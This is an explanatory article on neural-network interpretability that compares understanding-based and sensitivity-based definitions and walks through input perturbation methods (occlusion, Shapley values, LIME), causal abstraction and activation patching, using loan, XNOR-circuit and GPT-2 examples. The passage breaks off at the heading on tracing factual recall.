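# Interventions on internal activations: from perturbing a network's inputs to testing causal models of its mechanism

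## Two definitions of interpretability and the causal terms needed to compare them

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model arrives at its outputs. The word also names the research field that tries to increase it. The models are mostly neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers can study a network from outside, by changing its input and observing its output, or from inside, by changing the numbers it computes along the way. Working inside takes more effort, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what researchers want to know about the network, which varies across the literature.

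### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixel values of a mammogram or a loan applicant's income and debts. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes the network as nodes arranged in successive layers. Each node receives numbers from earlier nodes, computes a weighted sum, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result on. For a whole layer this is $h = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds a constant for each node, and $f$ is the non-linear function, which can be as simple as replacing negative numbers with zero.

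Training fixes the weights, while the values $h$, called the network's activations, vary with the input. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at each position is a running total of the layers' contributions. These contributions come from attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier position and adds a weighted mixture of information from them.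 The MLP layer is a small, ordinary neural network that works on each position separately. At the end, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the next token from these logits. An experimenter can read or overwrite any of these quantities, from a single number in an MLP layer to the whole residual stream at one position.

### Knowing the cause and knowing the response

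A much-cited definition of interpretability is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* credits it to Tim Miller in the chapter *Interpretability*. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses "an observer" instead of "a human" and takes the definition from an earlier paper by Biran and Cotton. This is the understanding definition, under which interpretability depends on whether someone grasps why the model produced its output.

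Under the sensitivity definition, a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can say how its output changes when its input changes. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines "what if" local explainability as a person's ability to determine "how small changes to a given input affect the model output" when they already know the original prediction. The idea need not be limited to small changes. *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability* (Gall, 2018), a trade-press article, gives a looser definition that covers any change in the input or in the algorithm's parameters, and adds that a person can have this ability "without necessarily knowing why".

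The sensitivity definition differs from a similar one that Molnar takes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), on which a model is interpretable to the degree that a human can consistently predict its result. That definition concerns the result for each input, while the sensitivity definition concerns differences between results. The two coincide for someone who can predict every result exactly, since they can work out every difference by subtraction, but they can differ for real people, who predict imperfectly. A loan officer with a good rule of thumb may predict the model's decision correctly for nineteen applicants in twenty and still have no idea whether asking for a slightly smaller loan would get the current applicant approved. Another officer may know exactly what would get this applicant approved but be unable to predict the decision for the next one.

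Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, find Kim's and Miller's definitions closely aligned, and say the main difference is Miller's emphasis on the cause. Other writers present the ideas together without choosing between them. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, first calls a model fully interpretable when a human can understand the full set of causes of an output, then offers consistent prediction as another definition. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Interpretability?* joins tracing the model's reasoning and knowing which inputs influenced the output with an "or".

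A small example shows that the choice of definition matters. Suppose a bank's network takes an applicant's monthly income, existing debt payments and instalment on the new loan, and approves the loan when at least 1,500 would be left over. An applicant with an income of 3,000, debt payments of 1,200 and an instalment of 500 would keep 1,300, so the network refuses. If a loan officer has a table of the network's answers for every combination of figures, the officer can say what any change would do. For example, cutting the debt payments by 300 would bring approval, but cutting them by 100 would not. The table therefore gives the officer everything the sensitivity definition requires.

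But two different networks fit that table. One subtracts debts from income to get spare income, then checks whether that covers the instalment with 1,500 left over. The other adds debts and instalment to get total outgoings, then checks whether income covers those with 1,500 left over. The two agree on every applicant, so the officer cannot tell from the table which steps led to this refusal.

How serious that gap is depends on what counts as a cause. Woodward (1997) holds that a good explanation lets one say what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, the officer already has a good part of the reason, since the applicant would have got the loan with lower debts. The table leaves out everything between the figures and the answer. Mittelstadt makes the same distinction, between a model's behaviour (its outputs) and its functionality (the calculations inside it).

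An explanation can also give the cause of a decision without helping anyone predict what the network would do in other cases. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the network refused the loan because its internal risk score was above the cut-off. This may be true, and the score may be the last cause before the refusal, but the applicant cannot work out from it whether a smaller loan, a higher income or any other change would have helped. Such a thin reason seems to give hardly any understanding, and a decent one would mention the applicant's debts. But the reason that mentions the debts is better largely because it supports a prediction, so the two definitions are related even though they are distinct.

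### The causal vocabulary

Researchers use terms from the general study of causation to describe causes inside a network. The definitions below follow *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), and use the loan as the example.

- A variable is a quantity that can take different values. Debts is a variable, with the value 1,200 for this applicant; spare income is another, with the value 1,800.
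- A mechanism is the rule that gives a variable its value from the values of other variables. "Spare income = income − debts" is a mechanism, and from 3,000 and 1,200 it yields 1,800.
- A causal model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each. Add the rule "approve if spare income − instalment is at least 1,500" to the one above, supply the three input figures, and the result is a complete causal model of the loan decision.
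- An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its mechanism would have given, and lets everything downstream recompute. Set spare income to 2,200 and leave the three inputs alone: the applicant now keeps 1,700, and the model approves.
- A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. "Had this applicant's debts been 900, the model would have approved" is true, because 1,600 would have been left.

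Geiger and colleagues write the mechanism of a variable $X$ as a function $F_X$ from the values of all the variables to a value for $X$. An intervention replaces $F_X$ with a constant function that returns the chosen value $x$, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. It can therefore affect only $X$ and the variables causally downstream of it. In the encyclopedia's example, the gas on a grill is turned up high, but someone overrides the usual mechanism and sets the flame to low. The meat comes out rare, and the gas stays at high.

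Interventions and counterfactuals are closely related, but Miller's survey associates them with different questions. It classes a "what if" question as a kind of how-question, answered by simulating a change. A why-question is harder because answering it requires undoing what happened and simulating other causes. Nobody can do this directly with people or economies, since the past happens only once. With a neural network, an experimenter can observe the counterfactual by running the same input again with a single value altered and everything else exactly the same.

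This does not settle what a cause is. Philosophers have tried to define causes by counterfactuals of the form "if $c$ had not occurred, $e$ would not have occurred", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version. One familiar difficulty arises when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Suppose a bank turns away anyone under eighteen and anyone with a recent default. When it turns away a seventeen-year-old with a recent default, neither the age nor the default counts as a cause under this definition, because the bank would still refuse if only one of them were removed.

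### Why having all the weights is not enough

A neural network is a causal model in the sense just given. Its activations are the variables, and its layer formulas, including their weights, are the mechanisms. Anyone who has the weights can compute the effect of any intervention on any activation. So the causal account that interpretability researchers seem to be looking for exists in full before they start.

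Erasmus and colleagues fully accept this conclusion. For a network that sorts mammograms by tissue density, a list of all its weights, the pixel values and the rule for choosing the most likely class explain its output for a given image in the same way that a law of nature and some initial conditions explain the motion of a steel bearing. They argue that added complexity never turns an explanation into something else, though it can prevent people from understanding it. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people understand better. Geiger and colleagues also grant that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" and say the problem is that those facts don't convey any higher-level principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who can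 measure and move every atom at will but still does not understand the system the atoms make up.

Slack and colleagues have some evidence on how soon this sets in. They asked 1,000 people online to work through small models by hand, including a neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes. A worksheet showed every weight and led them through the arithmetic. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, leaving the earlier working in view but giving no blanks for redoing it. They chose inputs for which guessing would succeed half the time. Of the 930 people whose answers they counted, 556 (60%) got the network's original output right and 499 (54%) got the changed one right, which is statistically no better than guessing. For decision trees, 717 got the original output right and 719 got the changed one right.

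The participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar arithmetic, and some may not have understood the task, as the paper acknowledges. A specialist could surely manage three nodes. But the participants had the entire causal account on the page, and most had just worked through it correctly, yet as a group they still could not say how the output would respond to a small change. The study did not test whether they understood what caused the output, so it bears directly only on the sensitivity definition.

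### Two questions for an experiment

The 2026 paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* calls the definitions of Kim and Miller influential but largely descriptive. To use either definition in an experiment, researchers have to restate it as a question that the result could answer.

This is fairly easy for the sensitivity definition. A researcher predicts how a given change of input will change the output, then makes the change and compares the result with the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this test into its definition of an interpretable model. Let $\Delta \ell_y$ be the observed change in the logit of answer $y$, and let $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ be the change that the explanation implies, computed without running the altered model. The definition requires $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$ for a stated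 tolerance $\xi$. It allows changes to internal concept variables as well as to input tokens, so the same test applies inside the network. Perturbation methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses around one input, provide evidence about changes to the input.

No experiment can check every change to a network's input. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, and that there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible images of just 100 black-or-white pixels. Any claim to know how a network responds must therefore be based on a sample of inputs, or on some knowledge of structure that makes checking every input unnecessary.

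The understanding definition is harder to turn into a test, because it mentions a human. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate the model's behaviour. But one can test whether the proposed cause is present in the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own. The two loan networks above are behaviourally faithful accounts of each other, but not explanatorily faithful ones. An experiment therefore has to test whether the network's output depends on some internal quantity in the way that the stated reason implies.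 A positive result would show that there is something true to understand, though not that anybody has understood it.

Geiger and colleagues propose a way to answer that question. A researcher writes a causal model simple enough to read and states which activations in the network correspond to which variables in the model. The researcher then intervenes on the model and the network in matching ways and compares their outputs. If the outputs agree under all the matched interventions, the readable model is a causal abstraction of the network.

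In the bank's case, suppose a researcher suspects that a certain node carries the applicant's spare income. The researcher runs the refused applicant through the network again and sets that node to 2,200. The spare-income model predicts approval, with 1,700 left over. If the node instead carries total outgoings, the network subtracts 2,200 from an income of 3,000, finds 800 left, and outputs a refusal. The two networks match on every row of the officer's table, but this intervention on a hidden variable distinguishes them.

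## Changing the input: what perturbation shows and what it leaves undecided

Perturbing the input requires no access to a network's hidden variables. A researcher picks an input, changes it in several ways, runs the network on each changed version, and summarizes the outputs in a readable form, such as a heat map or a short list of weighted words. Methods differ mainly in which changes they make and how they summarize the results.

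### Removing and editing parts of an input

Occlusion removes one region of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a well-known version for image classifiers, in which a grey square slides across a photograph and the experimenter records the probability of the correct label. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a window of 20 by 20 pixels moves 10 pixels at a time and sets everything under it to zero. The heat map shows the absolute change in the score of the original answer, so it does not show whether a region counted for or against that answer.

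Changing one input at a time misses causes when any one of them would be enough to produce the output. A bank would refuse a seventeen-year-old with a recent default on either ground. Removing only the age or only the default leaves the refusal in place, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

Shapley-value attribution avoids this by removing features in every combination. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to unify several explanation methods. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

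$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in $v$ from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one by one. For the seventeen-year-old, let $v$ be 1 for a refusal. Adding the age first changes $v$ from 0 to 1, and adding it after the default changes nothing, so the age and the default each receive ½.

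Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows. The exact calculation needs an output for every subset of features, which is over a million subsets for twenty features, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

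They also have to decide what "absent" means, since a loan network cannot run without an income figure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to fill the gap: with values from a reference population, regardless of the other features, or with values that normally accompany those features. The first can produce an applicant who pays 1,200 a month in debts on an income of 900. The two choices give the same values only when the features are independent of one another.

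Language models usually sample their answers at random, which can violate some of the conditions behind Shapley values, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) instead compares whole distributions of responses. Its example code draws 40 responses to a prompt and 40 to a version with one word swapped for a synonym, turns the responses into vectors, and checks whether distances between the two groups exceed distances within them.

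A researcher can also edit an input so that one meaningful thing changes. Suppose the researcher wants to know how much food quality affects the star rating a classifier predicts from a restaurant review. Someone rewrites a favourable review to complain about the food but describe the service, noise and ambiance as before, and the researcher compares the two predicted ratings. Geiger and colleagues use this question, from the CEBaB benchmark, to show that such an effect can be represented by a causal model with just two variables, food quality and the predicted rating.

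### How LIME builds and checks an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To fit its simple model around an input $x$, LIME first redescribes $x$ as a list $x'$ of parts that can be present or absent. For text the parts are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. It then samples a neighbourhood by switching off random subsets of the parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches. Each sample has a list of ones and zeros, $z'$, and a corresponding altered input, $z$. LIME runs the network $f$ on every $z$ and gives samples closer to the original a higher weight, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ with only a few non-zero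 weights, choosing them to make

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

as small as possible. The weights $w$ are the explanation, and a large positive weight on "refund" would mean that the word pushed the network towards its answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten known features for any prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of those features. An alternative procedure that removed features one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single feature often doesn't change the prediction.

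They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the image regions behind each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same ten pictures both times, so the second look may account for some of the improvement, though probably not most of it.

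LIME can fail when its parts are the wrong ones. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, and switching patches off will not reveal the rule. It can also fail when the network's output curves sharply near $x$, because a linear model cannot follow it. A user therefore needs to know how well the simple model fits. Geiger and colleagues write LIME's fidelity as

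$$\text{LIME}(\mathcal{H},\mathcal{L},\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}) = \frac{1}{|\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}' \in \Delta_{\mathbf{x}}} \text{Distance}\Big(\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\text{Out}}_{\mathcal{L}}}\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{x}'})\big),\ \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}^{\text{Out}}_{\mathcal{H}}}\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\mathbf{x}'})\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model, and $\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}$ is a finite set of inputs $\mathbf{x}'$ near $\mathbf{x}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{x}'}$ is the network with its input set to $\mathbf{x}'$, Solve computes all its variables, and Proj keeps only the output. The formula averages the distance between the two models' outputs over these nearby inputs. Despite the name "fidelity", a lower number means closer agreement, and zero means perfect agreement. The formula weights all nearby inputs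 equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to closer ones when it fits the simple model.

### A causal test with only two variables

Setting a network's input to a chosen value is an intervention, even though it doesn't directly set anything inside the network. Geiger and colleagues use this to show that LIME's fidelity is a special case of their general measure of approximate causal abstraction. To apply the general measure, a researcher chooses how to score the similarity of the two models, which interventions to test, and how to combine the scores. The measure equals the formula above if the researcher uses the distance between outputs as the score, gives every input in $\Delta_{\mathbf{x}}$ an equal chance, and takes the mean of the scores.

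The causal models in this comparison have two variables, an input and an output, with an arrow between them. If the simple model is a decision tree, it also has intermediate steps, but the fidelity score doesn't measure whether these match steps in the network. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any way of computing the output from the input, though readers will naturally take the tree's steps for the network's.

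### Two circuits with the same truth table

Like the two loan networks, the circuits below agree on every input but take different steps, and with only sixteen possible inputs a reader can check the agreement in full. XNOR is an operation on two bits that gives 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Circuits $M$ and $M'$ each take four bits:

$$M = \text{XNOR}\big(\text{XNOR}(a_1,a_2),\ \text{XNOR}(a_3,a_4)\big)$$

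$$M' = \text{XNOR}\big(\text{XNOR}(a_1,a_3),\ \text{XNOR}(a_2,a_4)\big)$$

The circuits pair the bits differently, so their inner gates often hold different values.

| Input $a_1a_2a_3a_4$ | Inner gates of $M$ | Inner gates of $M'$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree on these four inputs and on the other twelve. Since $\text{XNOR}(a,b)$ equals $1 + a + b$ modulo 2, both circuits reduce to $1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4$ modulo 2, which is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. Flipping any single bit therefore flips the output of either circuit.

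Perturbing one of the sixteen inputs produces another of the sixteen, and the two circuits produce the same output on all of them. No set of perturbations, or summary of their results, can therefore distinguish $M$ from $M'$. If $M'$ is used as the readable model of $M$, its LIME fidelity loss is zero over the entire input space. Copying the value of an inner gate from one run into another does distinguish them, and a later section describes this interchange test.

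Sarpong and Commey list this blindness among the desirable properties of attribution methods. They call it implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical behaviour receive identical attributions. This makes sense under the sensitivity definition, because the models' behaviour doesn't differ, but under the understanding definition it prevents attributions from carrying any information about which steps led to the output.

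The summaries can also differ for a single truth table. For the input 1111, where "removing" a bit means setting it to 0, occlusion gives every bit the maximum score, because each removal changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are all zero, because the four bits are interchangeable, so their values are equal, and those values must sum to the difference between the output with all four bits and the output with none, which is 1 in both cases. A linear model with a constant term, fitted to 1111 and its four nearest neighbours, gives each bit a weight of 1 and fits perfectly. Fitted equally to all sixteen inputs, it gives each bit a weight of 0, predicts ½ for every input, and has a fidelity score of 0.5. Explanations also differ in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the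 same prediction was below 0.5.

Two trained networks would hardly ever match on every input as $M$ and $M'$ do, but a milder version of the problem arises within one network, where input changes with similar effects on the output can affect the activations differently. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted text in several ways and fed it to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Replacing 30% of tokens at random and replacing 30% of words at random altered the generated text almost equally, by 0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. But token replacement increased the estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy more than any other corruption did. The two corruptions also differed in how badly the model predicted the text, so their outputs can be told apart with a second measure.

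### Inputs unlike anything in training

Lowering an applicant's debts from 1,200 to 900 produces another ordinary input, but covering half of a brain scan with black squares produces an image unlike anything in a classifier's training data. The classifier's response to that image may have little to do with how it treats ordinary scans. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". The classifier changed its label to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible.

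They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on ordinary inputs, $p$, and on inputs with random parts removed, $p'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_c p'_c \log(p'_c/p_c)$, which is zero when the frequencies match. Some shift towards "healthy" is legitimate, since random masking sometimes covers the tumour. But the shift persisted when they left unmasked the central patches most likely to contain the tumour.

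The network really does label that blacked-out scan "healthy", but it is a mistake to treat the label as the effect of removing information. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own occlusion tests. Covering the regions that its maps marked as relevant usually reduced accuracy more than covering random regions, but on a finer grid, covering random regions sometimes reduced it more.

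One remedy is to make the altered inputs more natural. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes whole objects or parts from a photograph, uses another network to fill in a plausible background, and records the drop in the classifier's confidence. For one class of bird, removing "parrot" or "plumage" caused large drops and removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. In an automated summary, this was described as a sign that the classifier does not rely mainly on the beak or eye. But removing the parrot also removes the beak, and a beak covers few pixels, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the removed region.

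For text, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps that LIME would leave, so that "The movie was bad" does not become "movie bad". Half of the infills are meant to keep the predicted label and half to change it. The resulting word scores agreed better than LIME's with the words that human annotators had marked as important. On film reviews, they scored 0.681 against LIME's 0.510, where 0.5 is chance. This is weak evidence that the explanations describe the classifier, because an explanation that correctly reported the classifier's reliance on an irrelevant word would score lower. The infills can also affect the prediction, so replacing "terrible" with "great" measures the effect of adding "great" as well as the effect of removing "terrible".

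Fluent text may still be unusual for the network. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text without changing its meaning, includes look-alike letters and invisible characters, which a reader would never notice but which change the tokens. Researchers in other domains measure directly how unusual an altered input is. For example, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates the density of the original data around each altered series and flags those in sparse regions.

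Sridhar and colleagues keep the masked inputs and correct the outputs. They freeze the network and train one linear layer on its logits so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the full input. This often reduced the bias from masking as much as retraining the network did, with far less computation. But this training assumes that masking should never change the label, even when it hides the tumour. LIME also then explains the corrected network rather than the original.

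Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, leave the image intact and switch off the activations that derive from the region they want removed. They look for a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label. When they instead covered the other pixels of an ibex photograph with a fill colour, the search found pixels that still produced the label "ibex" but included no part of the animal, whichever colour they tried. Their own method found pixels on the ibex. Its pixel sets were also more robust than those from ordinary masking, though at a strict confidence setting they kept their label only about 20% of the time when pasted onto photographs of other things. The method requires access to the network's internals and works only for convolutional networks, and the switched-off activations can themselves be unnatural.

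### When changing the input is enough

Many companies sell access to language models without revealing weights or activations, so anyone studying those models has to work from prompts and responses. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) recommends perturbation methods for such models. If deleting "sort" from a request for code completely changes the program, the word influenced the output. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) varies the price information in prompts to a commercial model and uses Shapley values to divide the effect among items such as energy.

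In other cases, only the network's behaviour matters. An applicant who asks whether the bank would approve a smaller loan needs one more run of the network with a smaller instalment. This question uses the sensitivity definition, and the recorded output answers it better than most summaries do. In the circuits, the occlusion scores at 1111 correctly predict the effect of removing one bit but do not show that removing two restores the output. The Shapley values of zero do not predict even the effect of removing one bit.

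Input perturbation also partly satisfies the understanding definition. The students who noticed the snow learned a real cause of the classifier's mistakes without knowing anything about its activations. Similarly, someone who flips $a_1$ and sees the output of $M$ change has found a cause of that output. But they still cannot tell whether the circuit compared $a_1$ with $a_2$ or with $a_3$. To find out, they would have to change an intermediate value that the circuit computes.

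## Replacing an activation: how to run a patching experiment

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, and sees how the output changes. The steps below follow *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest full version of GPT-2, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

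1. Choose a behaviour and two inputs that differ in one respect. Here the second sentence could end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.
2. Run the network on both inputs and store the activations and outputs.
3. Run the network again on one of the inputs, the base. At the chosen activation, overwrite the value with the one stored from the other input, the source, and let everything downstream recompute.
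4. Measure how far the output has moved from its value on the base towards its value on the source.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers, token positions and components.

Most papers call the input that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Either can be the base, depending on whether the researcher wants to restore the behaviour or break it.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher takes the corrupted input as the base, gives one attention head its clean output, and gets a difference of 2.0. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such a result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

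$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.0 + 1.0}{3.0 + 1.0} = 75\%.$$

The shares of different components need not add up to 100%. A late component's clean value depends on the clean values of everything before it, so a late head can restore the answer just by passing on what earlier heads computed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then narrowing the search to single heads or neurons.

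### Choosing the inputs and the replacement

A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could use "The Louvre is in" as the second input. A component that recognizes a statement about a location does the same thing for both landmarks, so swapping its activation changes nothing. Using an Italian translation as the second input would instead find components that respond to the language of the prompt. The two inputs usually also need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

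Small decisions about the inputs can change the result. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject in the indirect object task, they missed most of the three heads that write the name to the output. When they altered the first mention and the indirect object instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

Researchers without a suitable second input can replace an activation with zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they replaced activations with their averages over a reference set, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Ordinary sentences from the task all repeat a name, and averaging over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so they used sentences with three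 different names.

Another option is to create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens at the start of the network, and then restore activations from the clean run. This works even when the input has no natural counterpart. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this method to models that answer questions about pictures, adding noise to every visual token and restoring one component at a time. But the outcome depends on the amount of noise, and with slightly too little the model may still answer correctly. Noise can also disrupt mechanisms unrelated to the missing information.

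Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer to take the replacement from a second ordinary input where one exists, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. The replacement is then a value the network produces by itself, although it may still be unnatural when combined with the rest of the base run.

### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the direction of patching matters with two small circuits. In both, the output depends on components A and B, and the corrupted input switches off both components.

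| Direction | Base | Source | Patching A alone if the output needs A and B | Patching A alone if the output needs A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | no effect, because B is still off | restores the output |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | breaks the output | no effect, because B is still on |

Denoising therefore misses components that only work together, and noising misses components that can substitute for each other. In transformers, a later head may depend on an earlier one, and two heads may supply the same information. Whether a component is sufficient or necessary also depends on the rest of the run. Clean activations that restore the answer in one corrupted sentence may not restore it in another that also lacks something else the network needs.

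### Choosing a measure

The probability of the right answer is easy to understand, but it responds unevenly to changes inside the network. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore missed one harmful head that the logit difference revealed.

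The logit difference is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it changes roughly in proportion to what a component adds to the residual stream. However, a patch that only destroys information can score as partial recovery. In the worked case, a patch that destroyed all information about the names would move the difference from −1.0 to about 0 and score 25%. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

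The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It detects both harmful and helpful components, but also changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### Direct and indirect effects

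Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that bypasses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect on health and an indirect effect through aspirin.

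Let $Y(x,z)$ be the output when a network runs on input $x$ with one component fixed at the value it takes on input $z$. For a base $b$ and a source $s$, the effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= Y(s,s) - Y(b,b),\\
\text{indirect} &= Y(b,s) - Y(b,b),\\
\text{direct} &= Y(s,b) - Y(b,b).
\end{aligned}$$

A single patched run measures the indirect effect. In the worked case this is 3.0, out of a total effect of 4.0.

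Vig and colleagues used these definitions to look for gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and replaced the activations of neurons at that word with their values from the "man" run. They did this for 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. In a separate test on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching the attention weights of 10 heads matched the effect of patching all 144.

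They also compared the effect of patching components jointly to the sum of their individual effects. For attention heads, the two differed by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Ranking neurons by their individual effects would therefore be a poor guide to what they do in combination.

### Tracing factual recall

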